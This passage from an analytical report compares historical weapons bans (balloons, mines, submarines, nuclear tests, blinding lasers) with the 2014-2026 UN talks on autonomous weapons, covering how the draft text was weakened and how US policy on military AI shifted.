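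The French army already had balloons when France accepted the first ban. By 1907 aircraft could do much more, so military value explains the French reversal better than possession does. Britain's reversal probably had more to do with its fear of bombardment from the air, against which its navy was no protection. Britain also risked little by ratifying, because the declaration applied only between its parties and stopped applying as soon as a non-party joined the war. France, Germany and Russia were outside it, so it would not have restrained Britain in any large European war.

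France, the leading user, rejected a limit on the weapon but proposed a limit on conduct that applied equally to artillery. It asked to extend the existing ban on bombarding undefended towns to bombardment "by any means whatsoever", and the conference agreed. A committee also voted 21 to 8 for an Italian proposal that any military balloon must be steerable and carry a military crew, which is close to a requirement for human control. The final declaration did not include this condition.

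The American position later followed a similar course. In May 1942, when the United States had a large bomber force, its War Department announced that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed". The legal reason was sound, since its enemies were not parties. In 2026 Ted Richard, a US Air Force lawyer writing for the Lieber Institute, recommended that the United States formally withdraw. Ukraine had used cheap balloons with satellite positioning to carry bombs and drones into Russia, and he wanted the United States to be free to do the same. Richard was giving his own opinion, not government policy, but his argument depends on what balloons can now do rather than on any the United States already has.

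### Leaving the mine ban without any mines

*The Hague and Ottawa Conventions* (Rutherford, 1999) points out that the Ottawa Convention, like the Hague bans of 1899, went ahead without the support of many major powers. The United States, Russia and China all had large stocks of mines and did not join. This is consistent with the idea that states oppose limits on weapons they already have, but all three also had military plans for mines, which could also explain why they stayed out.

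Possession cannot explain the 2025 withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty, because the five countries that wanted to be free to use antipersonnel mines had no operational stockpile of them. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June, Finland in July and Poland in August, and each withdrawal took effect six months later. Finland had finished destroying about a million mines in 2015, and Poland had destroyed a similar number by 2016. Estonia's defence minister said that his country had no plans at the time to develop, stockpile or use them.

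The governments cited Russia as their reason for withdrawing. It had never joined the convention, and it had laid mines across Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in 2022. As in the earlier illustration, the rule removed a capability from them but not from their rival. They were also lesser powers facing a major-power rival, the only threatened states that Risse found to be less favourable to arms control. His data end well before 2025, so the withdrawals are a small independent check on his result.

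Threat alone was not enough to make a state leave, since Norway also borders Russia and decided in 2025 to stay in. The five also had different histories with the treaty. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012 and had always been less committed to it than Norway, which hosted the negotiations in 1997. Ukraine, which was at war and still had Soviet-era mines, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention. Possession, military value and threat all gave Ukraine reason to do so, so its case helps less in deciding which of them mattered.

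The same sequence could occur with autonomous weapons. A government might turn against a ban because a neighbour that had not joined it had begun to use the weapons, and only later adopt them itself.

### Owners who wanted the weapon gone

Countries that had submarines disagreed about limiting them. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed abolishing them. Lord Lee, the First Lord of the Admiralty, said Britain had about 100 submarines totalling 80,000 tons and would scrap them all if the other countries did the same. France, which had a much smaller submarine fleet, refused and wanted the right to build up to 90,000 tons.

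Britain supported abolishing submarines and France opposed it, the reverse of what their possession of submarines would predict. Britain depended on imported food, and German submarines had come close to cutting off its supplies in 1917. It also had the world's strongest surface navy, and submarines could sink its ships at a fraction of their cost. Britain therefore had more to lose from other countries' submarines than to gain from its own. France could not afford to match the British navy and saw the submarine as a weapon for weaker powers. The United States opposed abolition in 1922 but supported it by the London conference of 1930, although it still had a large submarine fleet.

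The states with submarines could not agree to abolish them, so they settled for limits on numbers and conduct. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 allowed Britain, the United States and Japan 52,700 tons of submarines each, and it required submarines to follow the same rules as surface ships when attacking merchant vessels. The United States abandoned the conduct rule within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, when its navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. A state's negotiating position, even if sincere, may therefore not predict what it will do once the weapon becomes useful to it.

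A state that uses AI heavily might be in Britain's position. Even with many autonomous systems in its navy, it could support limits on cheap autonomous drones if the drones threatened its expensive ships more than they helped its navy.

### Tests that the testers no longer needed

The clearest cases of states seeking stronger limits on a technology they had already used involve weapons tests. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, after carrying out hundreds between them. France, which had tested its first bomb in 1960, and China, which was about to test one, did not sign. All of these states except China already had nuclear weapons, so their positions differed according to how far their programmes had advanced.

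The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty also let its sponsors keep testing underground, and the United States went on to conduct hundreds more such tests. Talks on a complete ban had stalled over inspections, with the Soviet Union offering up to three a year and the United States asking for seven. The treaty avoided that dispute because explosions in the air could be detected without inspectors. Public alarm at fallout and fear after the Cuban missile crisis the year before also encouraged agreement, so the maturity of the arsenals does not fully explain it.

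France and China later also finished a round of nuclear tests before signing a ban. In June 1995 President Chirac announced a final series of tests and promised that France would then sign a complete ban. France carried out six, the last in January 1996, partly to collect data for simulating explosions on computers. China tested in June and July 1996 and then stopped. Both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. The ban restricted them less than it would have a few years earlier, because they had just finished the tests they wanted.

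India, by contrast, refused to sign the treaty in 1996, though it had long supported limits on testing. Its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954, and India had supported negotiations on a full ban in 1993. It objected that the treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm, and also cited its own security. India had tested only once by then, in 1974, and it tested again in 1998. A ban restricted a state with an unfinished programme much more than it restricted the established nuclear powers. This is good evidence for the argument that established users like rules that bind latecomers, though even their support did not always last. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

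The American moratorium on destructive anti-satellite missile tests looks similar at first. The United States had destroyed two of its own satellites, one in 1985 and one in 2008. In April 2022, five months after a Russian test scattered more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct such tests again and asked other countries to do the same. That December, the UN General Assembly endorsed this commitment by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions.

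Four states that had destroyed satellites in missile tests split over the resolution for a moratorium on such tests. The United States voted yes, Russia and China voted no, and India abstained. Having the weapon therefore does not explain the American position. The United States relied on satellites more than any other country, so debris threatened it most, and further tests would have taught it little. The moratorium also let it keep the missiles, so it could take a firmer position against one kind of test while giving up almost no military capability. Russia and China complained that the resolution did not limit the development or possession of such weapons, and they preferred a treaty of their own design.

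Similar self-restraint would be harder with AI. A nuclear power can reach a point where another test explosion teaches it little, but autonomous weapons need new trials whenever their software or surroundings change, so the leading users may never feel they have tested enough. A trial of targeting software also leaves no seismic signal or debris for outsiders to detect. In the AI talks, supporters of regulation generally want more testing, because a poorly tested weapon is more likely to hit the wrong people.

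### A ban before the weapon spread

Blinding lasers show that a state developing a weapon may have little objection to a ban that comes early and is narrow enough. In the mid-1990s the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser, and a Chinese company was offering a portable one for sale. The Pentagon had resisted a ban for years, but in September 1995 it adopted a policy against lasers designed to blind people permanently, and it soon cancelled the rifle-mounted system. The parties to the CCW adopted a protocol against such weapons that October, and both the United States and China later joined it.

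No army yet depended on blinding lasers, so governments could give them up without replacing anything. Armies did depend on other lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and the protocol still allows these. It bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but not making or keeping them, and it exempts blinding that is a side effect of legitimate laser use. Military value explains the outcome well, since states gave up the lasers they needed least.

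Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite this precedent, but a ban on such weapons would come decades after guns such as Phalanx entered service. A ban could still come early for particular kinds, such as small drones that hunt people. The phrase "specifically designed" poses a harder problem. A laser meant to damage eyes differs physically from a rangefinder, at least in its power and optics, whereas two drones can be identical except for a few lines of code that determine whether the operator has to approve each attack.

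### Limits on something nobody can count

Under the older agreements, states could count ships or confirm that a state had destroyed its mines. Negotiators in 1930 could argue over tonnage because a submarine has a weight and spends much of its time in harbour, where it can be counted. Autonomy has no comparable measure. It is hard to tell from the number of drones a state owns how many can choose targets for themselves, and a software update can change that number overnight. Researchers repeating the mine study for AI would struggle to establish even which governments were using it and since when.

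A ban on autonomous weapons would be easier to accept if a state could comply by switching off a mode, because it could switch the mode on again the day its withdrawal took effect, or sooner if it was willing to cheat. Finland, by contrast, had to destroy a million mines to comply with the Ottawa Convention, and leaving the convention did not bring them back. Heavy users of AI might therefore agree to a ban more readily than the owners of earlier weapons did, but their rivals would have less reason to believe them.

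## What did the leading military users do in the UN talks on autonomous weapons?

The United States and Russia agreed to describe autonomous weapons and to affirm a role for human control, but by most accounts they cut much of the detail from the text, and neither would commit to a treaty. Among other states that make or use such weapons, Pakistan wanted the definition to cover more weapons, Turkey wanted looser wording on control, and France, Germany and Italy backed negotiations. Some of this happened in open session, for which the UN publishes unofficial automatic transcripts. The largest cuts happened in private, and outsiders know about them from participants who talked to reporters or campaigners.

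### From 2014 to the failed conference of 2021

States first discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in informal meetings in 2014, and the Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, humans must retain responsibility because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (quoted in Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). The principles allow the amount of human control to vary with the context, so they did not require any armed force to change a particular weapon.

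The group made little more progress before the CCW's sixth review conference in December 2021, which ended without an agreement to negotiate. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*, names the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the states that stood in the way. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began two months later, so the spread of AI-assisted drones in that war cannot have caused Russia's and the United States' initial opposition, though it could have hardened it.

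In 2023 the group was more specific, concluding that states should limit a weapon's types of target and the duration and scope of its operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. It then had until 2026 to turn such points into the elements of an instrument.

### The text before the cuts

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced a draft in 2024 and kept revising it. Bruun and colleagues describe the main disputes over it in 2025. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted that its definition of autonomous weapons include the word "lethal", while most states feared that this would exempt weapons that injure people or damage objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify a target as well as select and engage it, because they thought a wider one might include guided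 missiles. Bruun and colleagues trace these disagreements to states' vested interests in which weapons a future instrument would exclude.

States also disagreed about whether humanitarian law already required human control. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thought it did so implicitly. The United States called control and judgement useful guidance for complying with the law, but not requirements in themselves.

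In January 2026 the chair of the talks restored the word "identify" and removed a definition of "lethal". Acheson (2026) reports these changes in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, written for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The chair also edited the clause on bias, the risk that a system systematically misjudges certain people or objects. He changed "detect, correct or mitigate" to "prevent and mitigate" and removed a specific reference to AI models. He said he wanted the clause to cover more than such models, so removing the reference may have widened the rule.

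By July the draft prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects their users could not anticipate and limit, and it required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep both provisions.

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists four main parts of the draft's paragraph on human control. A responsible chain of command had to ensure that a human could assess whether the weapon's use met legal obligations and ethical considerations. Users had to set limits, such as on the type of target, the area, the time and the number of engagements. Only a human could change the weapon's targets and mission, and someone had to be able to deactivate it.

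Versions of the text from May and December 2025 restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, but this limit was later removed. The ICRC wanted it restored because other objects can stop being lawful targets. For example, a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may have only civilians on board by the time a weapon reaches it. The ICRC did not say which states had wanted the limit removed.

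On 31 August, the first day of the group's last session, Brazil read a statement on behalf of 39 parties that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. They included France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Evidently, some states with sizeable armed forces and arms industries found the detailed version acceptable.

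### How the text shrank

On Thursday, 3 September, the chair circulated a compromise that deleted a paragraph from the prohibitions. Austria said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. The chair explained that some delegations would not accept the word "shall" in it because that is treaty language, and that changing it to "should" might have weakened existing obligations.

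Most delegations that spoke that day could accept the result. Canada, France and South Korea said so, and Switzerland called it the minimum for moving forward and warned against further deletions. Russia called it a step in the right direction. The United States thought the main work left was a "technical exercise" to make sure the text stated the law correctly, according to the United Nations transcript. Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability and bias that the draft still contained.

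The next day, the safeguards on reliability were removed from the text. The fullest account is a Washington Post article, which Tan (2026) summarises in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. According to the article, American and Russian diplomats rewrote much of the text on the final day, removing the requirements that weapons behave predictably and reliably, the references to ethics, and a provision for humans to review targets identified by an AI system before an attack. The UN's cameras were off and campaigners had left the room. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, almost twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

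The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen. n-tv's *Bericht* (2026) repeats the story, so it adds no independent support, but other sources provide some. Before the session ended, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that opposition from the US and Russia had put an agreement in doubt. A week later, Austria complained in open session that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

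The table lists the main losses with the best available evidence of who wanted them. Much of the evidence about the final wording comes from the preparatory meeting for the review conference, held the following week, and is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Report adopted on 4 September | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
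| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Required | No mention | United States and Russia, in closed session |
| Ethics | Part of human control | No mention | United States and Russia, in closed session |
| Applicable law | International law, "in particular" humanitarian law | Law applicable in armed conflict | Turkey, in open session; Human Rights Watch also blames Russia and the United States |
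| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit | Prohibited | Weaker wording, according to Brazil | Not known |
| Changes to a weapon's mission | Only by a human | Missing, according to France | Not known |
| Paragraph on manufacturing and other matters | Among the prohibitions | Deleted | "Some delegations", according to the chair |
| Bias | "Prevent and mitigate" | Less firm than Mexico wanted | Not known |

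Turkey is the only state whose request is publicly recorded under its own name. Accounts of the closed session do not distinguish American requests from Russian ones, although the two governments had asked for different things in public.

The limit on changing a weapon's mission was probably dropped in the last hours of the meeting. Early on Friday evening, Turkey was still stating for the record how it interpreted a clause on mission parameters, and the following week France listed limits on such changes among the missing elements. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The official date is 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock.

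The adopted report still defined the weapons, repeated that those unable to comply with humanitarian law are prohibited, and linked compliance to human control and judgement. The United States praised it for explaining "the necessity for control and human judgment". This praise goes somewhat further than the US view in 2025 that control and judgement were only useful guidance, but the United States was accepting a general statement in a non-binding report that contained few of the details.

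### Which demands protected a state's own weapons?

Turkey's demands fit its own industry most closely. On 31 August it objected that one clause could restrict weapons that need some autonomy to finish a mission or defend themselves when jamming or a cyberattack cuts their communications. That is a practical problem for a country that exports armed drones, including the Kargu-2. Turkey wanted the text to say that human control does not mean constant direct control. On the last day it raised a point that a country without an arms industry would have little reason to mention. According to the United Nations transcript, it said nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

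Several governments also defended an exemption in the definition of autonomous weapons. The definition excludes a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the "specific target or specific group of targets". Turkey insisted on keeping this exclusion in full, and Russia warned that any change would upset a delicate balance. Pakistan pointed out that armed forces usually define groups of targets by their characteristics. If "every tank in this valley" counted as a specific group, a munition that searched the valley for hours and chose which tanks to hit would fall outside the definition.

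Before the group adopted the report, the chair put on record a narrower reading of the exemption, in which it applies to a particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves, not to a category from which the weapon selects. He also recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do rather than what its makers designed it for. His reading is not part of the definition, so a government that wants a wide exemption can reopen the question when drafting resumes.

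States' positions on the word "lethal" are harder to connect with the weapons they own. Russia wanted the definition to require "causing death to a person", which would have left out attacks that only damage infrastructure, and the United States proposed "with lethal force". Either version might exempt a naval gun that shoots down missiles, which would suit both countries. But dozens of other states have similar guns, and most states in the talks wanted to delete the word, so owning such weapons does not explain who insisted on it. Both governments also had a procedural argument for keeping the word, because the group's mandate covers "lethal" systems.

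Russia also asked for a change that would have widened the definition to include systems whose sensors, command equipment and weapons are in separate units instead of in one device. Many modern drone networks work this way, so a state that only wanted to protect its own weapons should have kept quiet about them.

Some objections depended on which treaties a state had joined. Turkey rejected wording taken from Additional Protocol I's article on weapons reviews because it had never joined the protocol, and it would have had the same legal objection even if it had no autonomous weapons.

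The deletion of the predictability requirement looks more like self-interest, because it would be hardest to meet for weapons that rely on machine learning. Yet Tan reports that the Pentagon's own 2023 directive, then under revision, contained provisions similar to several of the deleted ones. The difficulty of making American weapons comply is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The United States may have objected mainly to an international text that others could hold it to.

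Ukraine, which uses AI-assisted drones in combat, called the detailed draft a solid basis for the outcome and did not ask for the same deletions in open session. But it warned that judgement and control "are not absolute", that the wording had to fit realistic combat, and that an instrument would work only if states were ready to accept it.

### Is existing law enough?

At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia said existing law was sufficient. It saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and said autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. The United States was less categorical, proposing that governments work out in more detail how the existing rules apply and voluntarily share how they implement them.

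Unwritten customary law binds states only where they follow a rule consistently and believe that the law obliges them to. Turkey argued that most of the obligations in the draft did not meet this test, so using "must" for them would create new law while appearing to describe existing law.

The ICRC replies that general rules leave too much to chance when a weapon selects its own targets. For instance, existing law forbids attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers, but the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not create a significant risk of hitting such soldiers. It therefore wants to prohibit all autonomous weapons aimed at people instead of relying on commanders to judge each attack. It also expects these weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals, where the law of armed conflict may not apply.

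Other supporters worry about accountability and inconsistent national rules. Humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. According to ThePrint, the chair summarized the concern that this leaves a gap in accountability. Austria warned that without common rules, a "myriad of national approaches" would undermine existing law.

The events of September count against the opponents' argument. Humanitarian law already prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can limit, and Brazil complained that the final report did not properly acknowledge even this. A government that is content with existing law should have little trouble restating it. The United States answered that states belong to different treaties and disagree about what the law is, so any restatement has to be exact. But if governments cannot agree on what the law requires of an autonomous weapon, they have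 no common standard, and that is a large part of the argument for writing one.

Singapore shared the hope for binding rules, but said that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states most capable of building and operating autonomous weapons. The ICRC's argument shows why new rules would be useful, but not how to get Russia or the United States to accept them.

None of these legal arguments depends on how much a state uses AI. Russia described its position as unchanged.

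### Rival plans for the review conference

The seventh review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran over into the 21st, had to decide what came next. Austria, Brazil and five other states put forward the most ambitious plan, which called for a draft protocol within a year. Løvold reports that the plan left the prohibitions for the negotiators to write. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the committee on the subject, proposed 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end. Some states that favoured a treaty hoped to shorten his timetable.

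In September, the United States had asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. At the conference, it favoured voluntary norms over a treaty, according to Jurist. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. India, one of the opponents in 2021, also preferred further discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology.

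Britain, France and Germany put more weight on an outcome that everyone could accept. France said the mandate could be to negotiate, but that it would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. Germany spoke of a "meaningful instrument" without specifying its legal form, and Britain asked for a way forward with broad support. France and Germany had also circulated a paper of options with Belgium and Singapore. One option was simply to continue the existing discussions, and Brazil said it would not accept that.

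Decisions in the UN talks require consensus, so Russia and the United States had less reason to compromise once it was clear that several large European states would settle for less than a treaty mandate.

### A dispute about who may speak

Russia began the conference by blocking its agenda, in a dispute that had little to do with autonomous weapons. It objected to how observer organisations took part, especially the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak only in a single slot at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". If any party complained that an observer had broken these conditions, the whole slot would end.

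The previous week Russia had made the same demand at two annual CCW meetings unrelated to AI, one on mines and booby traps and the other on explosive remnants of war. Both ended without adopting an agenda (Løvold 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). The United States and Britain also criticised the Russian conditions, so the two main opponents of a treaty, the United States and Russia, were on different sides.

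A state's vetoes are therefore not always evidence of its views on the subject under discussion. It would be at least partly wrong to count the blocked agenda as a Russian vote against limits on AI weapons.

Russia may still have welcomed the delay. United Nations transcripts show that in late August and again in September, it had let meetings on autonomous weapons go ahead on the understanding that observers would avoid accusations and that this would set no precedent. Evidently, it could put the dispute aside when it wanted a meeting to proceed.

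### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

At first a clear majority backed Schialer's plan, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. Jurist reported that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Over the next few days the delegates rewrote the plan until little of it was left. The sequence below comes from Løvold, who works for Lex International. Both Lex International and Stop Killer Robots advocate a treaty.

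| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with a "presumption" that it would be one, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
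| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Reuters independently confirmed part of this. On Friday it saw a draft containing a request for states to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures", which resembles the compromise that Løvold describes for that afternoon. The Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), also says that Russia repeatedly took the floor to raise objections and propose minor amendments.

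According to Løvold, Russia's last objections were to the terms "prohibitions and restrictions" and "negotiate", and the head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations.

These objections did not protect any particular weapon. The word "negotiate" would not have limited any system, and by 2:00 on Saturday the text no longer included a commitment to a binding result. Russia had also joined the consensus in September on a report that combined prohibitions with regulations. It could accept prohibitions and regulations as a description of existing law in a non-binding report, but not as the stated aim of a process that might produce new law. This position is consistent with Russia's view that no new rules are necessary, and it would apply equally to every autonomous weapon, whether Russia had it or not.

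The majority could have refused the weaker wording and let the conference fail. Brazil was one of the seven countries behind the one-year plan, but its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, argued against leaving "with empty hands". Many supporters of a treaty presumably reasoned the same way, since a failed conference would have left them without even a mandate to keep talking.

The conference ended shortly before five on Saturday morning, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador had presided, called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

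Under the mandate, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument by consensus. States will decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is finished, and any one of the 128 parties can block that decision too.

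## Did the United States change its position as its forces took up AI?

The United States opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons before its forces began adopting modern AI on a large scale, and it still opposed one in November 2026. Its support for voluntary rules changed much more. In 2023 it wrote a declaration on responsible military AI and recruited dozens of governments to endorse it. That work stopped in 2025 under a new administration. The Pentagon's biggest push to put AI into daily use came later, so growing use is unlikely to have caused the change.

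| Date | Use by American forces | Position on international rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Aegis and Phalanx already in service for decades; Project Maven starts | What matters legally is how people use a weapon, not how sophisticated it is |
| September 2020 | | Stresses the humanitarian benefits of autonomy |
| December 2021 | | Helps to block progress towards binding rules |
| February and March 2023 | | Launches the Political Declaration; says it is "not the right time" to negotiate a treaty |
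| August 2023 | Pentagon announces the Replicator drone programme | |
| March 2024 | | Hosts the first meeting of the Declaration's 54 endorsers |
| 2025 | GenAI.mil opens in December | Work on the Declaration stops |
| January 2026 | "AI-first" strategy | |
| March 2026 | | Refuses the term "human control" |
| November 2026 | | Proposes five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement |

### What the forces adopted

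American forces had autonomous weapons long before anyone proposed a treaty on them. In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States cites Phalanx and the Aegis air defence system as examples, saying its warships have used them "for decades without controversy". The Pentagon surveyed its own advanced weapons before defining autonomous weapons, and it meant the definition to cover both systems. Britain's old definition left such weapons out, but the United States protects them mostly by arguing that they are lawful.

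American forces then took up targeting software. Project Maven, which began in 2017, used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage, and in February 2024 American forces used such software to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The announcement date shows when the Pentagon committed to the idea, not when units had the drones.

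General-purpose AI arrived later still. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that Emil Michael, under secretary for research and engineering at the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Department of Defense), has said the department historically made too little use of AI. In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, which offers commercial AI models to its three million personnel, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The models include Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to the department's AI office. Three million is the number of people who may use the platform, so the number who actually use it could be lower.

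In the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), dated 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the forces to become "AI-first". He set up seven projects and wanted a first demonstration of each within six months. One is to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it). Another pairs elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with AI. Hegseth also wanted the forces to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He pointed to extra money from Congress but gave no total. On safety, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that a system may do something other than what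 its users intend.

### Three administrations against a treaty

Diplomats of the first Trump administration centred their case on the technology's benefits. In a statement to the Geneva expert group, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), they called using autonomy "to achieve humanitarian and security benefits" a principal challenge. In 2021, under the Biden administration, the United States helped to block binding rules, as did Japan and others, according to The Japan Times.

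In March 2023, after 33 Latin American and Caribbean states had called for urgent negotiations, the State Department (2023) answered that it was "not the right time". It said a negotiation would probably fail because governments still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they wanted to solve. It said they should first work out what existing law requires. The United States had already proposed a text for this purpose with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The State Department urged treaty supporters to back the text even if they saw it only as an intermediate step.

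A later American proposal, the Draft Articles, had the two tiers that treaty supporters wanted. Under the first, states would not design autonomous weapons to target civilians, to cause civilian harm that is invariably excessive, or to carry out attacks for which no commander is responsible. Under the second, soldiers could rely on other autonomous weapons in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance was lawful could depend on how well the weapon was likely to perform, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation. The United States presented the proposal as a way to implement existing law. It also welcomed the expert group's mandate because the mandate pointed towards "the ultimate goal of producing an instrument", though not necessarily a binding one.

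By November 2026 the United States was proposing a five-year mandate for talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). This is weaker than its 2023 proposal, which left room for a treaty after the groundwork. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the State Department had never promised to join a treaty, only argued that its proposal was a sensible first step for those who wanted one.

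The State Department's stated reason in 2023, confusion over definitions, also became much weaker once the expert group's report of September 2026 had defined the weapons. If that confusion had been the main obstacle, the department's opposition should have eased after the report, but it didn't.

The United States has changed its wording on human control less than single sessions suggest. In 2024 it quoted with approval a consensus report that called "control" necessary for obeying humanitarian law, and added that software could provide that control. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) recounts that in March 2026 US delegates rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The phrase had precedents in the Draft Articles, which required good faith, and the 2023 declaration, which asked for "appropriate care". Six months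 after rejecting the term, the United States praised a report that affirmed both control and judgement.

### A declaration built on Pentagon policy

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on 16 February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague. The Declaration covers much more than weapons. A 2023 commentary with the same title, by Pentagon officials Steene and Jenks, mentions payroll, recruitment and intelligence as well as software that advises commanders. Steene had helped develop the Declaration.

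Its ten measures include taking steps such as legal reviews to keep governments' use of AI lawful, having senior officials oversee the most consequential systems, and training users not to trust a machine's recommendations blindly. Each system should have "explicit, well-defined uses", and its makers should test it rigorously within those uses for as long as it is in service. Someone should be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Governments that endorse the measures promise to implement them and publish how they do so, but are not legally bound to.

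Support grew quickly. Vice President Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, and three weeks later there were 47 (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*). By March 2024, when the State Department brought together 161 participants from 60 countries, there were 54 (Akin Gump, 2024, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*). Austria, one of the most persistent advocates of a treaty, agreed to help chair the working groups. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, noted that some endorsers were not US treaty allies.

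The United States dropped one of the declaration's strongest commitments between the February and November versions. The February version had 12 points, one of which called for human control over all actions concerning nuclear weapons, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI*. The ten measures of the November version do not mention nuclear weapons. The same administration wrote both versions, so a change of government cannot explain the cut. Removing the commitment may have made the text easier to endorse. The administration still supported the idea, since Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

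The United States had already adopted as policy most of what the Declaration asked of it. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias to the Pentagon's ethical principles and cite its directive on autonomous weapons as an example of senior-level review. They add that the measure on transparency lets only a state's own defence staff audit a system. The State Department contrasted American openness with the "opaque policies of Russia and China". This fits the argument that an established user favours standards that it already meets and its competitors may not. But the United States was losing interest by 2025, when it still considered itself the leader in military AI and that motive should have been just as strong.

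The Declaration's process stopped with the change of administration in 2025, according to Just Security. The United States also sent a much smaller delegation to the 2026 REAIM summit in A Coruña than to the one in Seoul, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, and did not endorse the A Coruña text.

Hegseth's strategy shows how far the Pentagon had moved from its own earlier standards.

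| The Declaration, November 2023 | The strategy, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Systems have explicit, well-defined uses | Staff at every level experiment with general-purpose models |
| Rigorous testing throughout a system's life | Remove "blockers" in testing and certification; deploy new models within 30 days |
| Senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | Senior officials receive monthly reports, with speed as a leading measure |
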